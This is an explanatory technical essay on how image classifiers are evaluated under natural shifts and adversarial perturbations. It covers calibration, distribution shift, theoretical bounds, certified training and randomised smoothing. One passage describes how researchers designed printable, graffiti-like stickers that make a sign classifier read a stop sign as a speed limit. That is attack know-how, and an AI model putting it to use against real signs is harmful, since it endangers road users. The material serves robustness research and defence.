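# Error estimates under natural input variation and under adversarial perturbation

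## Errors, confidence and the ways an input can change

A road-sign reader is a program in a car that takes a picture from a forward-facing camera and returns the meaning of the sign in it, such as stop, no overtaking or speed limit 50. It is a classifier, a machine-learning model that gives each input one label from a fixed list. Developers train a classifier on examples whose labels they already know, then count its mistakes on a test set of other labelled examples kept out of training. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) includes a case study of sign readers that uses a German benchmark with 39,209 training pictures and 12,630 test pictures, covering 43 kinds of sign. If a reader gets 3% of the test pictures wrong, its estimated error rate is 3%.

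That estimate applies to pictures like the ones in the test set, but the car will also encounter other conditions on the road. There may be fog, or the car may cross into a country that draws its signs differently. Someone may also put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, in positions computed to make the reader report a speed limit. Only the stickers are meant to fool the reader. Researchers have developed largely separate families of error estimates for accidental and deliberate changes, and a developer who has one kind of estimate will be tempted to use it for the other kind of change. But an estimate made for one of these changes may not hold for another. For example, a proof about slight tampering with pixels may have no bearing on fog, and an error rate from foggy roads may not be useful once the stickers appear.

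### What an error estimate can be

The simplest estimate is a single error rate. *Speed limit warning fail* (Hyde, 2026) reports that Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, found that the MG ZS displayed the wrong speed limit one time in four. That rate is an average, so a driver cannot tell from it whether the display is wrong at a given moment.

A single rate also comes from a finite sample, so the true rate may be higher. An upper bound allows for that. Suppose a reader misreads 30 of 1,000 test pictures. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, puts the true rate at no more than 0.03 + √(ln 20 / 2000), or about 6.9%, and a bound of this kind fails for at most one test set in twenty. The calculation holds only if the pictures on the road come from the same source as the test pictures. A million test pictures with the same share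 of mistakes would tighten the bound to about 3.1%, but the bound would still apply only to pictures from that source. Other bounds cover a stated set of changes to the input, and researchers call such a bound a certificate when it has been proved.

A confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that the model returns with each label, so it applies to one input instead of a whole test set. A prediction set replaces the single label with a list, so a blurred sign might yield "speed limit 30, 50 or 80". A long list indicates doubt. Whoever builds the sets picks a coverage, say 90%, meaning that the list should contain the true label for 90% of inputs. The usual method, split conformal prediction, uses labelled examples from outside the training data to decide how inclusive the lists must be, so the coverage also depends on a past sample.

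### Confidence and calibration

A neural network computes a score for each possible label and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 for three signs become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network returns the label with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence, here 0.84. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to lower a loss, which is a penalty for bad predictions. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability on the true label. In this example the loss is 0.17 if the first sign is correct and 3.17 if the third is.

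A confidence of 0.84 can be read as a frequency of correct predictions only if the model is calibrated. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) explains calibration by grouping predictions by confidence. About 30% of all predictions with 30% confidence should be right, and likewise at every other level. In symbols, P(label is correct | confidence = c) = c for every c. A model is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower. Valdenegro-Toro considers overconfidence worse because it gives a false sense of security.

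Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts a number on the mismatch. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine predictions about pictures of cats, dogs and toads. With five bins the calculation looks like this:

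| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 2/9 × 0.045 = 0.010 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 4/9 × 0.062 = 0.028 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 3/9 × 0.200 = 0.067 |

The total is about 0.10, where perfect calibration would give 0. This toy model is a little underconfident between 0.6 and 0.8 and overconfident above that. The total doesn't show this difference because ECE ignores the sign of each gap.

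The ECE also depends on the bins. With ten bins instead of five, the same nine predictions give 0.18, or 0.24 if the one prediction with a confidence of exactly 0.70 goes into the higher bin instead of the lower one. Using only nine predictions exaggerates the problem, but it is among the most common complaints about ECE. *V-ECE* (2026) adds that the binned estimate tends to be too high. Small differences between ECE figures deserve little weight when evaluators used different bins.

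A model can also have a low ECE without being good. Pavlovic gives the example of a model that labels every picture "cat" with confidence 0.7. In a collection where seven in ten pictures show cats, its ECE is zero. In a collection where three in ten do, its confidence is still 0.7 but its accuracy is 0.3, so its ECE is 0.4. Calibration depends on the source of the inputs as well as the model, so a model can become miscalibrated without changing.

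### Inputs that someone has altered

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, describe two ways to pose the search for one. An attacker can look for the smallest change that flips the label, or can fix a size limit ε and look for the change within it that raises the loss most. Both need a measure of size, and the usual one is an Lp norm. If r lists the changes to all the numbers that make up a picture, then

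‖r‖ₚ = (Σ |rᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2, the Lp norm measures ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows without limit, only the largest change matters, which gives the L∞ norm. Researchers also speak of an L0 norm, which counts how many entries changed.

The choice of norm matters because two changes to an image can be the same size under one norm and very different sizes under another. Suppose a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is stored as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Shifting every number by 0.01, which nobody would notice, produces a change with an L2 norm of 0.55 and an L∞ norm of 0.01. Shifting a single number by 0.55 produces the same L2 norm but an L∞ norm of 0.55, which is fifty-five times larger.

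The perturbation ball of a picture is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it, as measured by a chosen norm. The norm and ε together define the threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do. Researchers generally pick ε so that a person would see little or no difference between the picture and any input in the ball. But many changes that leave a sign in the picture legible fall outside the ball. For example, tilting the camera by a few degrees changes most of the pixels.

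A real attacker does not have to keep the perturbation small. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes stickers meant to make a classifier take a stop sign for a speed limit of 45. The method starts from pictures of a sign at many distances and angles and searches for one pattern that misleads the classifier across all of them. It confines the pattern to the surface of the sign, since an attacker cannot repaint the background, and penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The stickers are in plain view, but the researchers shaped them to pass for graffiti, which drivers are used to seeing and ignoring.

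The standard defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average of the worst losses small, taking the worst separately within the ball around each training example (x, y):

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖r‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(x + r, y; θ) ]

In practice, the training program attacks the current model at each step by changing pixel values in the direction that increases the loss, then adjusts the weights using the altered images. This search finds a strong perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one. According to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, training this way can take up to fifty times as much computation as standard training.

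### Changes that nobody aimed at the model

Natural variation is any change to an input that nobody chose in order to make the model fail. Real graffiti on a stop sign is one example. Berghoff and colleagues list ordinary stickers among the conditions a sign-reading system will meet in cities, along with weather, damaged signs, and dirty or ageing camera sensors. Whether a change is natural depends on how it came about, which the picture alone may not show. Eykholt and colleagues printed a photograph of a stop sign with real graffiti next to their own doctored sign, and the two look much alike.

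Some researchers simulate natural variation by adding noise, blur or artificial fog to a clean test set. These changes are called corruptions. ImageNet-C, for example, is a corrupted version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With this method, the true labels remain known and researchers can control the severity. Other researchers collect natural distribution shifts, which consist of unmodified data from a new source. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten such datasets in *WILDS*, including wildlife photographs from new cameras, tissue slides from a new hospital and product reviews by new users. They argued that synthetic changes make for clean experiments but need not resemble the changes a model encounters in deployment. However, they included only datasets on which the shift caused a large drop in performance, and left out several where it did not, such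 as one on recognising objects from cars in different locations. Results on WILDS therefore show how much natural shifts can reduce performance, but provide little evidence of how often large drops occur.

Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the data changes. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while the relation p(y|x) between an input x and its true label y stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the examples of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night, and of fog heavier than the designers expected.

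Label shift is covariate shift with the roles of x and y swapped. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, define it as a change in p(y), the mix of labels, with p(x|y) fixed. Their motivating example is medical diagnosis. Diseases cause symptoms, so a disease can become more common while its symptoms stay the same. Label shift can change error rates considerably. Suppose a sign reader handles two kinds of sign and misreads 2% of speed limits and 20% of roadworks warnings. On test roads where 5% of signs are roadworks warnings, its overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%. On a stretch under construction, where the share is 40%, the rate is 9.2%, even though each kind of sign looks the same as before. Anyone who knows the new mix can calculate the new rate from the old test results. Under covariate shift, this isn't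 possible when the new inputs resemble nothing in the test set.

In a subpopulation shift, the groups in the data stay the same but their proportions change. Koh and colleagues write the training data as a mixture Σ q(d) P(d), where each domain d might be a region or a demographic group and q(d) is its share, and let the shares differ at test time. They usually score a model by its worst group, since average performance can be high even when the model does badly on a small group. If the test domains are entirely new, as with the unseen hospital, they call the problem domain generalization.

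Foreign signs fit these definitions poorly. Replacing an Austrian warning sign with its German counterpart is a covariate shift, because the drawing changes but the meaning stays the same. But *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß, 2021) matched up 24 kinds of Austrian sign and found no German version for four of them. And a red ring around the number 50 means a limit of 50 kilometres per hour in Germany and 50 miles per hour in Britain, so p(y|x) has changed, which Hodge and colleagues call concept shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) attributes the popularity of covariate and label shift to their intuitive appeal and easy computation, and notes the criticism, which these examples support, that neither is enough alone for common tasks.

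### The cost of using the wrong estimate

Evaluating a model involves choosing which input changes to allow and whether to guard against the worst of them or a typical one. The second choice can change how the same model is judged. For example, if a camera can tilt up to 15 degrees either way, a model might misread a particular sign only when the tilt is between 14 and 15 degrees to the left. Berghoff and colleagues score a model by the fraction of signs it reads correctly under every permitted tilt, so this sign counts as a failure. But if all tilts in the range are equally likely, the model has only a 1 in 30 chance of misreading it.

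Someone who treats the worst-case score as a forecast for ordinary driving may reject a reader that is fit for use. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary where nobody is attacking, and that safety requires the risk of failure to be below an acceptable limit, not necessarily zero. Zhao is arguing for a rival measure, the probability of failure under random changes, and its quality depends on the assumption about which changes are likely. For example, the tilts of real cameras may well not be spread evenly across the range.

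The opposite mistake, relying on the 1 in 30 figure when an adversary controls the tilt, is more dangerous, because the adversary will choose 14.5 degrees to the left every time. Berghoff and colleagues want compulsory test criteria for both random and targeted changes in safety-critical systems, though they acknowledge that not every attack is realistic in every use. Attacking a sign reader requires little access. Eykholt and colleagues observed when they picked their target that an attacker with no access to the car's systems can still walk up to the sign.

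## Worst-case error, random error and error on shifted data defined

Suppose the sign reader from the earlier example misreads every sign when the camera tilts between 14 and 15 degrees to the left, and makes no other errors. Its error rate is zero on a test set of level pictures, 1 in 30 under random tilts, and 100% against an adversary who controls the tilt. In a new fleet of cars, the rate depends on how the factory mounts the cameras. It is zero if they are all level and 100% if they all lean 14.5 degrees to the left.

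These four figures are the reader's standard error, adversarial error, failure probability and shifted error. To define them in general, let f be the classifier, P the source distribution (the distribution of the training and test data), Q the distribution in deployment, ε the radius of the perturbation ball, and Pr probability.

| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Standard error | R(P) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ], with (x, y) from P |
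| Adversarial error | A(ε) = Pr[ some r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε gives f(x + r) ≠ y ], with (x, y) from P |
| Failure probability of one input | F(x, y) = Pr[ f(x + r) ≠ y ], with r from a chosen noise distribution |
| Shifted error | R(Q) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ], with (x, y) from Q |

The failure probability is defined for a single input, and averaging it over inputs from P gives a rate comparable with the other three. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) credits Webb and colleagues (2018) with probabilistic robustness, which is 1 − F(x, y). Instead of averaging, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, count an input as an error if its failure probability is above a fixed tolerance. The tilting reader fails with probability 3.3% on every sign, so by this count its error is 100% at a tolerance of 1% and zero at a tolerance of 5%.

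The formula for adversarial error treats y, the label of the original picture, as the correct label for every picture in the ball. If ε is large enough to turn a 30 into a passable 80, even the best possible classifier has some adversarial error. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, point out that with two classes this error can be zero only if the classes lie at least 2ε apart. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) also discusses "exact-in-the-ball" risk, which compares the prediction for each altered picture with that picture's own true label, so an optimal classifier can score zero. Measuring this risk requires knowing the true label of every altered picture. The results that follow all keep the original label.

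### Which changes count, and how one gets picked

The definitions differ in which input changes they allow and in how one is selected. The set of allowed changes may be a norm ball or consist of realistic changes such as tilt, snow or a new camera. The evaluator can take the worst change, draw one at random, or use whatever occurs in deployment. Grouping the last two together gives a two-by-two table of allowed changes against selection method.

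| | Worst allowed change | Change drawn at random or supplied by deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Norm ball | Adversarial error | Failure probability under noise inside the ball |
| Realistic changes | Worst-case error over tilt, snow and so on | Shifted error |

The two choices are separate, though people often assume that natural changes are always typical and that worst cases always come from attackers. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) took one frame from each of 3,139 videos and collected the neighbouring frames, up to ten on either side, that human reviewers judged to look the same. A classifier scores a point only if it is right on every frame in the set. This is a worst-case score on unaltered frames, so it belongs in the bottom left cell. Shankar and colleagues note that replacing the set of frames with a norm ball would give ordinary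 adversarial accuracy. Worst-case error can be much higher than per-frame error. If a classifier gets 1% of frames wrong and its mistakes are independent, it fails somewhere in 19% of 21-frame sets. If its mistakes always affect all 21 frames together, it fails in only 1% of sets.

Photographs selected because a model failed on them are harder to classify. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built a test set of such photographs called ImageNet-A. They downloaded photographs and deleted every one that a pair of ResNet-50 networks, a common type of image classifier, got right, along with any for which either network gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 survived this filter, and after a further cut for variety the researchers picked 80 by hand. Those two ResNet-50s have 100% error on the resulting set by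 construction, so this figure doesn't measure how often they fail on dragonflies. For any other model, ImageNet-A is an unusual source of unmodified pictures, and the error on it is a shifted error. Which kind of error the photographs measure therefore depends on the model being tested. There is also no original picture from which to measure a distance ε.

Gaussian noise adds an independent draw from a normal distribution, with standard deviation σ, to every number in the picture. No ball contains all the possible noise, because a draw can be arbitrarily large. Gaussian noise is also one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so it could go in either row, though the column matters more. If Q is the distribution of noisy pictures with their original labels, then averaging the failure probability over inputs from P gives exactly R(Q). An average failure probability is therefore a shifted error for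 a shift that the evaluator specified. In practice, anyone can generate a million noisy pictures with known labels, while pictures from a new hospital have to be collected there and labelled.

Even for a norm-bounded attack, the measured error is at most A(ε) and may be lower, because the attack program may overlook perturbations that would have worked. The program outputs a particular collection of altered pictures, and the model's error on them is a shifted error for that collection. If someone then tests a second model on the same pictures, the situation is the same as with ImageNet-A. The table therefore sorts evaluations rather than pictures, and each evaluation consists of a model, a set of changes and a rule for picking from that set.

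### Orderings that hold and orderings that fail

Suppose the noise never leaves the ball. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) builds this condition into its definition of probabilistic robustness. Then for any input (x, y) there are two possibilities. Either no perturbation in the ball causes a mistake, in which case F(x, y) = 0, or at least one does, in which case the input counts as 1 towards the adversarial error, and F(x, y), being a probability, is at most 1. In both cases the failure probability is no larger than the input's contribution to A(ε). Averaging over inputs gives

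average of F(x, y) ≤ A(ε)

The standard error obeys the same bound, R(P) ≤ A(ε), because r = 0 is an allowed perturbation. The proof doesn't need a norm ball, so it also covers tilts. The gap between random and worst-case error can be almost as large as possible, because a single bad point in the ball makes the input an adversarial error even if random noise has zero probability of hitting it. Robey and colleagues use this gap to justify their tolerance, arguing that worst-case training overcompensates for rare events.

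There is no matching inequality between standard error and failure probability. An appendix to *PixelDefend* (2017) constructs a counterexample on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes. It starts with a network that has 92.0% accuracy on test pictures and 87.3% on randomly perturbed ones. A second network scores how untypical each picture is. Only 175 of the 10,000 test pictures score above a certain threshold, but 9,874 of the perturbed ones do. The new classifier copies the original below that threshold and guesses at random above it. Its accuracy is about 90.6% on the test set but only about 11.0% under random perturbation. Even without running an attack, the inequality above shows that its adversarial error for the same limit on the perturbation must be at least 89%.

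The error on an arbitrary shift can be higher or lower than the adversarial error. It is higher for the sign reader described earlier, which misreads 2% of speed limits and 20% of roadworks warnings, if no perturbation in the ball changes any of its answers. Its adversarial error then equals its standard error, 2.9%, while its shifted error on the stretch under construction is 9.2%. The shifted error is lower in the case of a classifier that labels a single number A if it is below zero and B if it is above. If the source has A at −0.1 and B at +0.1, the adversarial error with ε = 0.2 is 100%, but the shifted error is zero on a new source with A at −5 and B at +5.

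The effects of adversarial training on accuracy are also mixed. Earlier studies found that it lowers accuracy under distribution shift, for instance when a misleading correlation in the training data is missing from the test data. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) builds on these findings and identifies conditions under which adversarial perturbations raise that accuracy.

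### Adversarial error as the worst of many shifts

Adversarial error does bound the shifted error for one family of shifts. Describing the family takes the idea of a coupling, which is a way of pairing the examples of one distribution with those of another so that each side keeps its proper proportions. The infinity-Wasserstein distance W∞(P, Q) is at most ε if some coupling moves no example by more than ε, apart from a set of probability zero. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) describes it informally as perturbing each point by at most ε. For the comparison with adversarial error, every example must also keep its label, so the mix of labels stays as it was. Pydi and Jog prove that

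A(ε) = the largest R(Q) over all Q with W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε and labels kept

The proof first shows that R(Q) ≤ A(ε) for any such Q. If a pair (x, x′) is drawn from Q's coupling and the model misclassifies x′, then x′ − x is a harmful perturbation of x of size at most ε, so x counts towards the adversarial error. The proof then constructs a Q that reaches this bound by moving each picture that has a harmful perturbation to a misclassified point within distance ε and leaving the rest where they are. No picture moves further than ε, and the error on the new distribution is A(ε). Most of the work in the paper is showing that these points can be chosen consistently enough for the new distribution to be well defined.

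Adversarial error is therefore an upper bound on error under a natural shift, as long as the shift changes every picture only slightly. This condition is strict, because a common limit for small colour pictures is 8/255, or about 0.03, in the L∞ norm. A camera that darkens every picture by a tenth lowers a pixel value of 0.9 by 0.09, nearly three times the limit. The roadworks example also fails the condition, because its shift changes the mix of labels rather than the individual pictures.

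### Letting a few examples move anywhere

Total variation distance handles a changed mix. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of examples or, equivalently, the smallest fraction of examples that a coupling must move at all:

TV(P, Q) = largest value of |P(S) − Q(S)| over all sets S

The model's mistakes are one such set, so R(Q) ≤ R(P) + TV(P, Q). When the share of roadworks warnings rises from 5% to 40%, the total variation distance is 0.35 and the bound is 37.9%, while the true error is 9.2%. The bound is loose because it allows for the model misreading every extra sign. Total variation also does not depend on how far an example moves. A new sensor that changes every picture imperceptibly can produce a distance of 1 even though W∞ is tiny, which makes the bound useless.

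The Lévy–Prokhorov distance combines the two ideas. For a fixed ε, it is the smallest fraction of examples that a coupling must move by more than ε:

LP(P, Q) = smallest value of Pr[ ‖z − z′‖ > ε ] over all couplings of z from P with z′ from Q

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, prove that any Q with LP(P, Q) ≤ ρ can arise from P in two steps. First every example moves by at most ε, and then a fraction of at most ρ moves anywhere. In the proof, the best coupling of P and Q moves at most a fraction ρ of examples farther than ε. Making only the shorter moves gives an intermediate distribution within W∞ distance ε of P. Moving the remaining examples then changes the distribution by at most ρ in total variation. The set of allowed shifts reduces to the infinity-Wasserstein ball when ρ = 0 and to the total variation ball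 when ε = 0.

The two earlier bounds now combine. If short moves keep the label, they can raise the error to A(ε) at most, and moving a further fraction ρ can add at most ρ:

R(Q) ≤ A(ε) + ρ

A model with 12% adversarial error would have at most 17% error after a shift in which 95% of pictures change only slightly and 5% are entirely new. But ε and ρ are hard to know beforehand. Nearly every picture from a new hospital is far from every old one when measured in pixels, so ρ is close to 1 for any small ε. Aolaritei and colleagues use the distance to build prediction sets, and they reduce this problem by measuring the shift on a single score per example instead of on the whole picture.

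### Adversarial examples as a consequence of errors in noise

All these results start from adversarial error and bound something else. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) start from error in noise instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, they argue that small adversarial perturbations should be expected, given how often image classifiers fail on noisy images. Both kinds of error depend on the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. Error in noise is the fraction of noisy images that fall in that set, while adversarial error depends on how close the set comes to the clean image.

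The exact relation is simplest when the boundary between right and wrong answers is a flat plane, so that the error set is a half-space. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the plane can carry a picture across. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. If the picture crosses with probability μ, the distance d to the plane must satisfy

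d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. A standard normal variable falls below −2.326 with probability 1%. So if σ = 0.1 and the model misreads 1% of noisy copies, the boundary lies 0.1 × 2.326 = 0.233 away. The noise itself is far longer, because its length grows with the number n of values in the picture, roughly as σ√n.

| Picture | n | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the boundary |
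|---|---|---|---|
| One colour pixel | 3 | 0.17 | 0.233 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 5.54 | 0.233 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 38.8 | 0.233 |

On the largest picture, random noise of length 38.8 causes an error one time in a hundred, while a well-chosen change about 167 times shorter causes one every time. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues similarly observed that the decision boundary appears far away in most random directions but is nearly always close in some direction. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) had already related the two kinds of robustness in theory, and found that small perturbations can still cause errors when the attacker may search only a small random selection of directions.

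Reducing the error rate in noise moves the boundary away very slowly. Cutting the rate from 1% to one in a million moves the boundary from a distance of 0.233 to 0.475, and moving it to a distance of 1 would require a rate below one in 10²³. No test could measure such a rate, so a model may pass every feasible noise test and still have an adversarial example at distance 1, even though the noise has length 38.8. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) calls this combination a paradox of apparent stability and concludes that the number of random samples needed to detect the weakness may grow exponentially with the dimension. Errors in noise are therefore evidence of nearby adversarial examples, but passing a noise test is only weak evidence of safety.

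The boundary of a neural network is not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula holds. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the model made errors 1% of the time, then used a gradient-based attack to find the nearest error. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, the distance to that error was close to the half-space prediction for most pictures. The adversarially trained model deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. Individual pictures can also deviate from the prediction. For one photograph of a panda, the rate of one particular wrong label under noise predicted an error at distance 0.246. An attack targeting that label found one at 0.189, and an attack that allowed any wrong label found one at 0.024.

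Ford and colleagues also cite the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for any model, whether or not its boundary is flat. If a model misclassifies a fraction μ of the noisy copies of a picture, with μ below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ Φ⁻¹(μ). The theorem does not limit the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error. Suppose a model misclassified everything more than about 39 units from a clean 224-by-224 picture and nothing closer. With σ = 0.1, it could fail on 1% of noisy copies, and most of the others would lie just inside the boundary, as the theorem requires, but the clean picture would still be about 39 units from any error. For clean pictures, the argument therefore depends on the finding that real networks behave roughly as if their boundaries were flat, and Ford and colleagues report an exception.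 An adversarially trained model for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary model but did no better in noise.

Researchers can use this connection to detect defences that only appear to work. Several published defences had only hidden the gradients that attack programs follow, so the attacks missed mistakes that were still there. Ford and colleagues tested such defences in Gaussian noise and saw no improvement, so a random test that takes little compute would have exposed them.

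The argument is of little use beyond noise. It assumes that every altered picture is a clean one plus Gaussian noise and keeps its label, which does not describe a photograph from a new hospital. It also does not extend to all corruptions. On CIFAR-10 pictures with the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained model was 55.3% accurate and the ordinary one 85.7%. Results for fog were similar. An ImageNet model trained on noise was 57% accurate on severely noisy pictures but only 10% accurate on the published copies of the same pictures, which differed by barely visible JPEG compression.

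### Worst cases over realistic changes

If the ball is the wrong set for fog and snow, one remedy is to change the set and keep the worst case. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, do this with what they call a model of natural variation. It is a function G(x, δ) that takes a picture x and a setting δ and returns the same scene under other conditions, such as light or heavy snow. The corresponding error is

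Pr[ some δ in Δ gives f(G(x, δ)) ≠ y ]

where Δ is the set of allowed settings. Choosing G(x, δ) = x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε gives back adversarial error, and letting δ be an angle of rotation gives the tilting camera. The changed pictures can lie very far from x in pixel distance, but there are far fewer ways to vary them, since δ may have only eight components where the picture has thousands.

Rotation can be written as a geometric formula, but there is no formula for turning a sunny street into a snowy one. For such cases, Robey and colleagues learn G from two sets of photographs, one sunny and one snowy, which need not show the same places. They use an existing image-translation system whose networks learn to separate the content of a picture from its conditions. Combining the content of a sunny picture with various settings for the conditions yields snowy versions of it, and training makes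 these versions more like the snowy set as a whole. They then use G to train the classifier on the worst of several randomly drawn settings, or on a setting found by following the gradient. On parts of ImageNet-C, this raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points over the baseline methods.

The proof that adversarial error bounds shifted error works here too. If every real snowy picture were G(x, δ) for some sunny picture x with the same label and some δ in Δ, and the sunny pictures followed the source distribution, then the error on real snow could not exceed the worst-case error over G. Nobody can check that condition for a learned G. Even if the generated pictures resemble the snowy pile as a whole, individual signs may not keep their meaning. A generator that turned some 30s into snowy 80s, and as many 80s into snowy 30s, could match the pile equally well. G may also be unable to produce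 kinds of snow that are missing from the pile. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), extends the work on real-world shifts from training to certificates.

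## Guarantees within a perturbation ball and what they say outside it

Robust accuracy is one minus the adversarial error. Nobody can test every point in a perturbation ball, so researchers bound robust accuracy from above and below. An attack program may miss harmful perturbations, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound. A verifier searches for a proof that no perturbation in the ball changes the model's answer. It may fail to find one for an input that is in fact safe, so certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the verifier proves safe, is a lower bound.

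One simple kind of verifier sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, illustrate this with a toy network that computes 2 − max(0, x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, the maximum between 0 and 2, and the output between 0 and 2, so no allowed input gives a negative output. In a deep network the ranges become much wider than they need to be. Certified training adjusts the weights so that they stay narrow enough for a proof. The benchmark by Mao and colleagues shows the difference this makes, here for L∞ balls:

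| Data and ε | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial (PGD) | 99.43% | about 0% | 93.83% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Certified (TAPS) | 98.56% | 93.95% | 94.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 78.71% | about 0% | 35.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified (SABR) | 52.71% | 35.34% | 36.11% |

The verifier had 1,000 seconds per picture and proved nothing about the first ten pictures, so the zeros are not evidence that adversarially trained networks are fragile. On this evidence, the robust accuracy of the first MNIST network could be anywhere from about 0 to 93.83%, while that of the second is known to within a percentage point. On CIFAR-10, that precision comes with a considerable loss of clean accuracy, which reaches 91.27% for a network of the same design with standard training.

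### Randomised smoothing

Range-based verifiers struggle with networks large enough for ImageNet. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by treating the network as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and build a new one, g. To classify a picture, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ many times, runs f on every noisy copy and returns the most common label. If f gives the top label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, then g returns the same label for every picture within an L2 distance of

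R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

The proof is easiest with two labels. An attacker who moves the picture by δ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that give the top label to 99% of the original cloud (p_A = 0.99), the one whose top-label share falls most has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half while ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Ford and colleagues used the same half-space and distance to predict where the nearest error of an ordinary network lies, with the flat boundary as an approximation. Because the flat boundary is the worst case in this proof, the radius holds whatever the real boundary looks like, though only for g and not for f. Cohen and colleagues also prove that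 the two probabilities alone cannot justify a larger ball.

In practice, p_A has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance that the certified radius is too large. Even if all 100,000 copies get that label, the lower bound is 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. With the noise level tuned for each radius, certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet pictures was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. More noise allows larger radii but makes pictures harder to classify, and the smoothed classifiers' clean accuracy fell from 67% to 44% as the noise increased. Other researchers have since applied smoothing to calibration and to prediction sets.

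### Harmless changes outside the ball

A radius of 1.16 is small for a 224-by-224 colour picture, which has 150,528 numbers. Brightening every number by 0.1 moves the picture by 0.1 × √150,528, or about 38.8, which is 33 times the radius. The certificate covers uniform brightening only up to 0.003, less than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. A person would easily read the brighter sign, and the model may well classify it correctly, but the certificate provides no evidence either way.

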